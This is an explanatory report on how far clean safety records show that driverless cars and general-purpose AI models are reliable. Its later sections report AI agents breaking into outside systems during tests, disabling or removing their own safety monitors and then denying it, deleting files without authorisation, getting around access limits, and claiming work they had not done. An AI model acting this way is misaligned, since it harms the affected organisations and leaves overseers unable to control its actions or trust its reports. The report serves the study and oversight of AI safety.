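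### How well anyone understands the failures

Understanding AI also examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo seemed to have made a mistake, it was usually too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

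These reports show a pattern, but they come from Waymo and describe only faults that have already appeared. Engineers have no equivalent of the crack-growth formula for a system that learned to drive from data. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove that the design of such software is correct. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or hand over control would be routine for a person. If so, what human drivers find difficult is a poor guide to what engineers should test.

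Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes began with human mistakes, so they are a poor test of mistakes that only software makes.

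### Staged deployment

A company can't collect hundreds of millions of miles before it carries its first passenger, so it starts with a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and co-authors call this *confidence bootstrapping*. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they argue that the practice is inevitable and that companies should limit the risk because their initial confidence may be mistaken. Rushby and colleagues applied the same idea to new airliners.

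Bishop and co-authors use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how likely the next stage is to pass without a failure. They look only a limited distance ahead, which they call the confidence horizon. The worst-case formula from the section on zero failures shows how this works. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its cars have no dangerous fault, or one too rare to matter, and the cars have driven a million miles without a failure. The company wants them to reach 250 million miles.

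| Length of each stage, compared with all earlier driving | Greatest chance of a failure in the next stage | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.4% | 58 |
| Equally long | 3% | 8 |
| Ten times as long | 7% | 3 |

The total chance of a failure is at most 10%, however the company divides the miles. Shorter stages make a frequent failure more likely to appear while few cars are on the road, so the company can stop before it happens many times, but they do not make a fault less likely to exist.

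Waymo has sometimes expanded faster than the rate in the middle row. It had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and drove about 120 million more in 2025. Its record includes crashes, so assessing it would require a version of the method that allows for occasional failures, such as the one Zhao and colleagues developed.

The calculation assumes that the next stage will be like the earlier ones, so the table overstates the evidence when a company doubles its miles by adding freeways or a snowy city. Expanding in stages also offers little protection against a rare event that affects the whole fleet. A company could complete all eight stages without a large power cut, then experience its first one with thousands of cars on the road.

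### When the logs lack detail

Each decision to expand depends on what the company recorded about earlier driving. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad published a study of safety monitors, which can override a car's planned manoeuvre. They examine logs that record that a monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or made the car brake for no reason. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

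A simplified case shows how. Suppose that a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and the log records four failures of unknown type. The assessor thinks two kinds of monitor are equally likely:

- The better monitor would miss two dangers and brake needlessly twice, on average.
- The worse monitor would miss almost no dangers (0.1 on average) but brake needlessly ten times.

The assessor can become overconfident by treating all four failures as missed dangers, a choice that seems cautious because missing a danger sounds worse than braking needlessly. The worse monitor fails more often, but it would almost never miss four dangers, so the assessor becomes practically certain of having the better one. If all four failures were actually needless braking, the chance of having the better monitor would be only 42%. Needless braking can also cause a crash if another car is close behind.

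## General-purpose AI: amount of use and changing versions

Waymo's cars all do the same job, so a mile is a reasonable unit of exposure for them. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, do many jobs. They can answer a question in one message or act as *agents*, which means they work through a long task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a company's files. A single count of uses can't measure exposure to both kinds of work.

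### The case for counting everyday use

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, its models would have 3 million conversations in 25 minutes, so evidence about them would accumulate much faster than it does for any airline or taxi fleet. By the rule of three, 3 million conversations without a particular kind of failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in a million conversations, provided someone would have noticed it.

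Gradual release strengthens the case for reliability. A developer can offer a model to a few users first and give it tools and permissions later, so that many faults appear while they can do little harm. Confidence bootstrapping for driverless cars uses the same reasoning.

Experience with one model may also be evidence about the next, because people will ask the new model for many of the same things. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes this argument. The company's researchers take recent conversations with the current model, remove the last response and have the new model generate a replacement. The share of replacements that show some unwanted behaviour, such as a false statement about the use of a tool, is their forecast of the rate after release. For releases in the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If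 the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full account of the method and compares it with tests OpenAI already used, which consist of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases, the true rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7. Everyday use of an old model can therefore reveal things about its successor that a collection of hard cases misses.

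But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 1.2 billion users each sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would still happen 6,000 times a week.

### From conversations to long tasks

A record of a billion ordinary conversations can show that a failure is rare only if ordinary conversations can trigger it. A chatbot without access to anyone's files cannot delete them, so a billion chats without a deleted file are no evidence about whether the same model would delete files as an agent with that access. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026 were using tools over many steps, so no number of uneventful chats could have ruled out the break-ins.

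Conversations are much easier to study than agent runs, as the data behind OpenAI's forecasts show. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out business customers, outside programs that call the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. For agents, they had 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees. If a particular failure had appeared in neither sample, the upper bounds on its rate would have been about 1 in 430,000 conversations and 1 in 40,000 agent runs.

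Agent runs are also longer, so they have more chances to fail. OpenAI notes that one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Suppose a run has 300 steps, each as risky as one chat message. A failure that occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages, the lowest rate the simulation can measure, would then occur in about 1 in 670 runs.

Replaying an agent's work with live tools would be difficult and possibly dangerous, because the new model might change real files or contact other systems. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When this model could consult the original files and past responses, a program that compared simulated runs with real ones could hardly distinguish them. The rates of misbehaviour in simulated runs of GPT-5.4 were close to those in real runs. This is good evidence that simulation can work for coding agents inside one company, but the runs did not include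 agents that handle strangers' money or email.

### A million runs on ten kinds of task

Suppose an agent completes a million runs without a serious failure, 100,000 on each of ten kinds of task. If its future work consists of the same ten kinds in the same proportions, and runs on the same kind of task fail independently, the record counts as a million trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million.

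Now suppose a customer gives the agent an eleventh kind of task. The record covers only ten kinds. Even if those were a random sample of all the kinds the agent might meet, the upper bound on the share of kinds with a serious fault would be 26%. They are unlikely to be random, because companies have reason to start with the tasks they expect to go well.

Most new work is partly like the old work, so its value as evidence lies between these extremes. Statisticians have a formula for this. If N trials belong to one group, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they are worth

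N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent trials for estimating an average across groups. The table applies it to the million runs, with each kind of task as a group of 100,000.

| Correlation between runs on the same kind of task | Independent trials per kind | Independent trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11 |

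The formula describes how precisely we can estimate an average, so it is only a rough guide to a record with no failures. But it shows that when each group is this large, even a correlation of 0.01 removes 99.9% of the apparent evidence.

Some measured correlations are much higher than that. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

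The correlation arose because the model's average answer to a question was usually wrong, and by different amounts on different questions. Answers to the same question varied independently around that average, so one answer did not influence another. If an agent followed the same pattern, repeated runs would be good evidence about a familiar task but poor evidence about a new one. However, the models in this study were fairly small and their mistakes were bad estimates, so we can't infer from them how correlated a large agent's serious failures would be.

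### Copies and competitors

All copies of a model share its faults, so one copy is no backup for another. A model from another company might seem like a more independent backup, and its clean record might seem like separate evidence that such models in general are safe.

Different models make many of the same mistakes, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

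Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

The correlation varies widely between models and tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to find pairs with low correlation in advance. They measured how much two models' texts have in common by how well a compression program could shorten them together. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, the pairs with the least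 in common still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most in common.

These correlations matter when a developer uses one model to check another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines leading models as judges of other models' responses. Judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 run in 100 and the checking model misses 1 in 100 such mistakes. If their errors were independent, a mistake would get through once in 10,000 runs. If their errors had a correlation of 0.42, one would get through once in 235 runs.

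Adding more models does not remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the prediction was probably too low. An assessor who measures only pairs can therefore underestimate how often all the models will fail together.

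All these figures come from questions that models often get wrong. Serious failures are too rare for anyone to measure their correlation this way, and it could be higher or lower. Until there is evidence about it, an assessor has no good reason to multiply two models' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

### New versions every few weeks

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability when a new model replaces the one that produced it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

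Customers can keep using a model after it loses the lead, so this figure overstates how quickly any one customer has to change models. But individual developers also release new versions often. The conversations that Williams and colleagues studied came from four successive versions of one OpenAI model over eight months.

Seven weeks is plenty of time to find common failures in chats, since a popular model can have millions of conversations in an hour. It is a short time for finding rare failures in long tasks. If customers run an agent on some risky kind of task 1,000 times a day, it will complete 49,000 runs in seven weeks. Even if none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 16,000 runs.

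Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For those 11, their simulation usually predicted the new rates better than an assumption of no change did. Across all 20, it was no more accurate than that assumption.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, so nobody could have estimated its rate from the previous model's own responses. Replaying that model's conversations with GPT-5.1 writing the responses would have revealed the behaviour before release, which is an advantage of simulation over simply reading the old record.

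Most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so people's use of ChatGPT had apparently not changed enough between the two versions to cause a larger error. This supports inheritance between similar chat models, but OpenAI warns that old conversations may not match how people use a more capable model or one with new tools.

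In OpenAI's pre-release test of agents, GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tracked. An old version's record is strong evidence that a new version is reliable only if the new one is very unlikely to be worse, and this test suggested that GPT-5.5 was worse.

### When capability, tools and permissions change together

Suppose a model drafts emails and a person checks each one before sending it. After a year, no email has gone to the wrong address. The company then adopts a more capable model, connects it to the customer database and lets it send emails by itself. The clean record covers the old model and the person together, as Waymo's record covers its software and remote staff, so it is almost no evidence about how often the new system might send a bad email. A log of every draft the person corrected would have given the company some evidence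 about this.

People also tend to give a more capable model different work. They may give it longer tasks and check its results less closely, so its failure rate per task could rise even if it does every one of the old model's tasks better. The 737 MAX had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because MCAS let a faulty sensor control the aircraft in a way it previously could not.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such changes undermine the methods that developers borrow from older industries. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aviation and nuclear power, safety cases depend on the system having clear boundaries, a stable architecture and known ways of failing. But developers of general-purpose models discover many of a model's abilities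 after training it, and its risks change with its prompts, tools and further training. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when the model changes, so it can't assume that its customers will use the version it assessed.

This is a strong objection to relying on one safety case for everything a model might do. It is weaker against a safety case for one product, because the company that builds the product can keep more of it unchanged. Airliner designs also change somewhat, as the dispute over the 787 showed.

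### Frozen versions, narrow uses and better logs

Suppose an insurance company uses a model only to sort letters into ten categories. It keeps the model version, instructions and surrounding software the same, and gives the model no other access. It records the category of every letter and checks the results.

The company wants to show that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000 in each category. By the rule of three, it needs 300,000 letters per category without such an error, or 3 million in total. At 10,000 letters a day, divided evenly among the categories, this takes 300 days. In that time, the lead on Epoch AI's index would probably have changed about six times. To build its record, the company has to go without better models for most of a year, much as aircraft manufacturers delay new materials and technologies.

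Because the company logs each category of letter separately, it can reweight its overall error rate if the mix of letters changes, as in the example of the army's rifles. It can also see when a category has so few letters that a record without errors is weak evidence of reliability.

A general-purpose model is harder to confine to one use than an aircraft part. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that what such a system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and connections to other systems. They consider methods for anticipating misuse immature. The insurance company's record therefore supports its claim only if staff and letter-writers cannot make the model do something else. A letter that contains instructions to the model is a new kind of input, even if it belongs to a familiar category.

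### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A company may never collect enough well-sorted runs of a frozen version of a complex agent, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. This is possible with language models because they usually generate words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a safe response many times and then a harmful one, and a test that records only whether one response was safe misses this.

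*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

They also found a way to estimate such small probabilities from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful responses more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose that 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each of those 50 was a thousand times less likely in the original model. The estimate for the original is 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the original model had instead given 500 safe responses, they would give an upper bound of only 1 in 170. The researchers' estimates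 matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method estimates the risk of a known prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the riskiest prompts in a test to estimate how risky the worst prompts would be in a much larger set. Let p be the chance of a harmful response to a prompt so risky that only one in n is riskier. They found that plotting log(−log p) against log n often gives nearly a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger n.

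The table shows how this works for an invented model. If we write each chance as 1 in 10ᵏ, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by the same factor, here two-thirds. The first two rows come from tests on 1,000 prompts, and the rest come from the line.

| Number of prompts | k | Chance of a harmful response to the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
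| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | about 1 in 15 |

The invented model would look very safe in a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each, but the forecast shows that a determined user with a million prompts could find one that often works.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this measure, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a large error, but the rule of three doesn't estimate the risk of the worst unseen prompt at all.

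They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones would take six. They also assumed that the test and real prompts come from the same mixture, which would be wrong if people adapt their prompts to the model or find new uses for it.

Even with the same mixture of prompts, a test can be too small to include a rare but dangerous kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. Extrapolating from the model's responses to ordinary prompts cannot show how it responds to the rare kind.

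They found that this problem also occurred in practice. Using real prompts that people had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly use a small sample of inputs to forecast the worst results on a large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of new forecasts by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible gave a median improvement of only 3.3-fold on toxic prompts for one small model. The technique might eventually make a short record more informative, but each model would need this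 training, and a developer would still need prompts that resemble the dangerous ones.

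## General-purpose AI: noticing and understanding failures

Forecasts of rare failures based on tests depend on someone having noticed the failures in those tests. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered serious failures that they had missed for weeks or months. Their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests and training.

### Two kinds of delay

*Delay in detection* is the time between a failure and the developer learning of it. *Delay in disclosure* is the time from then until the developer or someone else makes it public.

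On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

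OpenAI took longer to disclose an incident in Australia. On 19 June, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later. The Australian government said the portal held aggregated data and no patients' medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

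Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, the firm that ran the tests told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay in detection | Delay in disclosure |
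|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 8 weeks | At least 6 weeks |
| Google, three companies | May | By late July | 18 September | Up to 13 weeks | At least 7 weeks |

A company can disclose a failure sooner by deciding to, but detecting one sooner is harder because the company has to look for failures it doesn't know about. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for taking until September to notify his government of the breach. An email on 12 August would have answered most of that complaint, but the breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to eight weeks.

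OpenAI also identified or published other incidents months after they happened. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 on OpenAI's own reporting page, most of them from May or June. The count may be incomplete, because the company was still reviewing its agents' internet use in late September, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

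Sometimes people saw a warning without recognising what it meant. OpenAI traces the activity behind the Hugging Face attack to training runs it began in May and June. In many of these runs, agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw agents using the internet and contacting one another as early as late May. Outsiders may have had evidence earlier. Idealogeek reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found signs of unexpected agent activity on public websites going back to at least March, though Transluce could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

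### What the silence was worth

Suppose someone had assessed Anthropic's tests in mid-July. Nobody had recorded a break-in, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one in 47,000 runs. The search then found six break-ins, a rate of one in 23,500 runs, which is twice the supposed upper bound.

Before the search, it would have been a mistake to assume that someone would notice a break-in, because that depended on a victim complaining or a member of staff happening to read the right transcript. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Australia is investigating why its systems missed the Medicare breach. If each of the six break-ins independently had a 5% chance of coming to light without a search, there was a 74% chance that all six would stay hidden. Hearing of no break-ins would have been certain if there were none, so it was only 1.4 times as likely in that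 case as if there were six. The 5% is a guess, but with any figure near it, hearing of no break-ins would be weak evidence that there were none.

The absence of reported incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was closer to one piece of evidence than to four. All four companies had incidents in tests run by the same firm, Irregular, which says the incidents were part of the same issue.

Slow detection is especially damaging when models change often. Suppose that each hidden failure has the same chance of being found in any given week, and that finding one takes m weeks on average. The chance that someone has found a failure t weeks after it happened is then 1 − e^(−t/m). For a model in steady use for T weeks, a clean record on the last day is worth only

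T − m(1 − e^(−T/m))

weeks of fully observed use. If T is seven weeks, about as long as the leading model usually stays in front, and m is ten, the result is two weeks. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore three and a half times as high as the rule of three suggests. If nobody has found a failure by week 26, the same seven weeks of use count as just over six. By then, however, many customers will have moved to a newer model.

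These incidents are poor evidence about how often a customer's agent breaks into systems. They happened in tests and training, where developers often leave out the safeguards they build into their products, and Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The incidents are much better evidence about how well developers detect failures, because the developers had records of their own runs and still took weeks or months to find the failures.

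### What people find when they look

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs. All 19 came from 10 of the runs. If the actions had been independent, we would expect to find them in about 18 runs, so an agent that overstepped once was more likely to do so again. It is therefore better to count runs than actions. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

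That is almost 2,000 times the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's search, but the two figures measure different things. This one counts unsanctioned actions, which can be harmless, whereas Anthropic was looking for access to real organisations. Both samples come from situations that testers chose to create, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary work.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied failures in everyday programming. They collected 16,586 reports that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity. In 134 cases, an agent had permanently deleted code, data or files without authorisation, and in 100 it had got around limits on its access.

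A failure entered this sample of public complaints only if a user noticed it, blamed the agent and posted about it. Nobody knows how many tasks the same tools completed in the meantime, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 547. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a small error, so the 60% probably overstates how severe the typical failure is.

Quiet failures are the most likely to be missing from a record. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud computing for a small dataset, and it chose an expensive database without warning. The developer found out six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 for a service that should have cost about $30. If the extra cost had been $5 a month, the developer might never have noticed.

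### When a failing agent reports on itself

A user often learns what an agent did by asking it. In 86 of the 547 incidents, or about one in six, the agent claimed to have done something when there was no evidence that it had. In one case, the agent said it had reversed an unauthorised change, but the change was still there.

Monitoring that an agent can alter has the same weakness. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents in OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, and told the programmer it had not. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, so the total delay was at most 17 days, far shorter than in the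 summer.

If serious failures also interfere with reporting, the average detection probability is misleading. Suppose an agent has 1,000 failures, and people notice 90% of the 900 minor ones but only 10% of the 100 serious ones, which is 82% overall. An assessor who applied that 82% to serious failures would overstate the strength of a clean record about eightfold.

Developers also use AI models to check other models' work, but the checking models can miss failures too. In one case that OpenAI published, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The model that graded the agent's answers marked some right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

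In training, a missed failure can make later failures more likely. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so an agent that cheats undetected and scores well becomes more likely to cheat again. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher quoted in Financiarul, suspects that this contributed to the Hugging Face attack. His explanation is still a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to treat poor detection as a possible cause of failures, as well as a reason some go unrecorded.

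### Reporting rules

Three laws require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable models to report some failures to a public authority.

| Law | In effect from | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
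| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

In all three, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it limits how long the developer can take to disclose an incident, but not how long it takes to detect one. If California's 15 days had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to California, and the deadline would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner.

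The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that on 16 October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with ten practices for handling incidents in training and testing. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report the most dangerous security incidents within 72 hours, but it has not become law. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

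Aviation does better on near misses because its reporting systems cover events that harmed nobody. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that removed its monitor and denied it might qualify, depending on whether its behavior showed that higher risk. The Medicare breach probably would not, because it injured nobody. The new federal guidance is broader but voluntary. It covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, whether or not harm follows.

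Google's explanation for not announcing Gemini's break-ins shows what a narrow definition can leave out. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company said it did not need to because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped before doing further damage. An airline crew who avoided a collision after an alert could say the same, but aviation's reporting systems collect such reports because the next alert might come too late.

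Protections for people who report problems also differ. NASA's confidential system lets pilots admit their own mistakes, while California protects certain employees who raise concerns about their employer. California's approach could reveal failures that managers want to hide, but it gives the company little reason to volunteer an embarrassing near miss.

AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB, which doesn't need an airline's consent to investigate. Anthropic said it was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its incidents with access to all the transcripts. That is more access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic chose to grant it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, and that developers can strongly influence the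 timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The paper proposes four levels of audit. Today's best practice reaches the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems change often.

Public incident databases depend heavily on what companies and journalists disclose. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that includes an entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry has an AI-written summary and is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement. A researcher who had searched such a database in June would have found nothing about break-ins that had already happened. The lack of an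 entry would have been even weaker evidence of reliability than the lack of an announcement from Anthropic, because the database could list a failure only after the company had disclosed it.

### Do developers know why their models fail?

Even complete reporting would only show what had already gone wrong. Engineers who understand metal fatigue can say where the next crack is likely to appear and how soon they need to inspect that spot, but AI developers can rarely say where their systems are likely to fail next or how soon they need to check them.

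After the October incidents, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It was considering whether its models had followed instructions too zealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions should prevent most repeats if the models read "send no messages" too broadly, but a tendency to evade monitoring could cause similar failures in tasks where nobody gave such an instruction.

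Anthropic could explain its own cases more fully. In its instructions, it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

That explains how the break-ins began, but not what each model did when it met evidence that its targets were real. The three models responded differently:

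- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars gave the year as 2026.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

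The newest model behaved best, which is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this, because the three situations differed and weren't designed as a comparison. An engineer comparing the reliability of different parts would test many copies of each under the same load.

Anthropic's account also relies partly on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which can leave out the real cause of a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. So if a model writes nothing about evading a monitor, that is weak evidence that evasion played no part in its decision.

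### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal workings. Its clearest results do seem to show mechanisms behind failures. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why one of Anthropic's models sometimes makes up facts about people. They identified *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. By default, some features lead the model to respond that it doesn't know the answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. If a name activates these features but the model has little information about the person, the model makes up an answer. The researchers checked this by altering the features directly, and the model then made up an answer about a person it would normally have said it didn't know.

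A tester who understands this mechanism knows to try names that are only slightly familiar to the model, but not how often users will ask about them. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each analysis covers one prompt, so even a full explanation of one answer doesn't show whether the same mechanism operates for other prompts.

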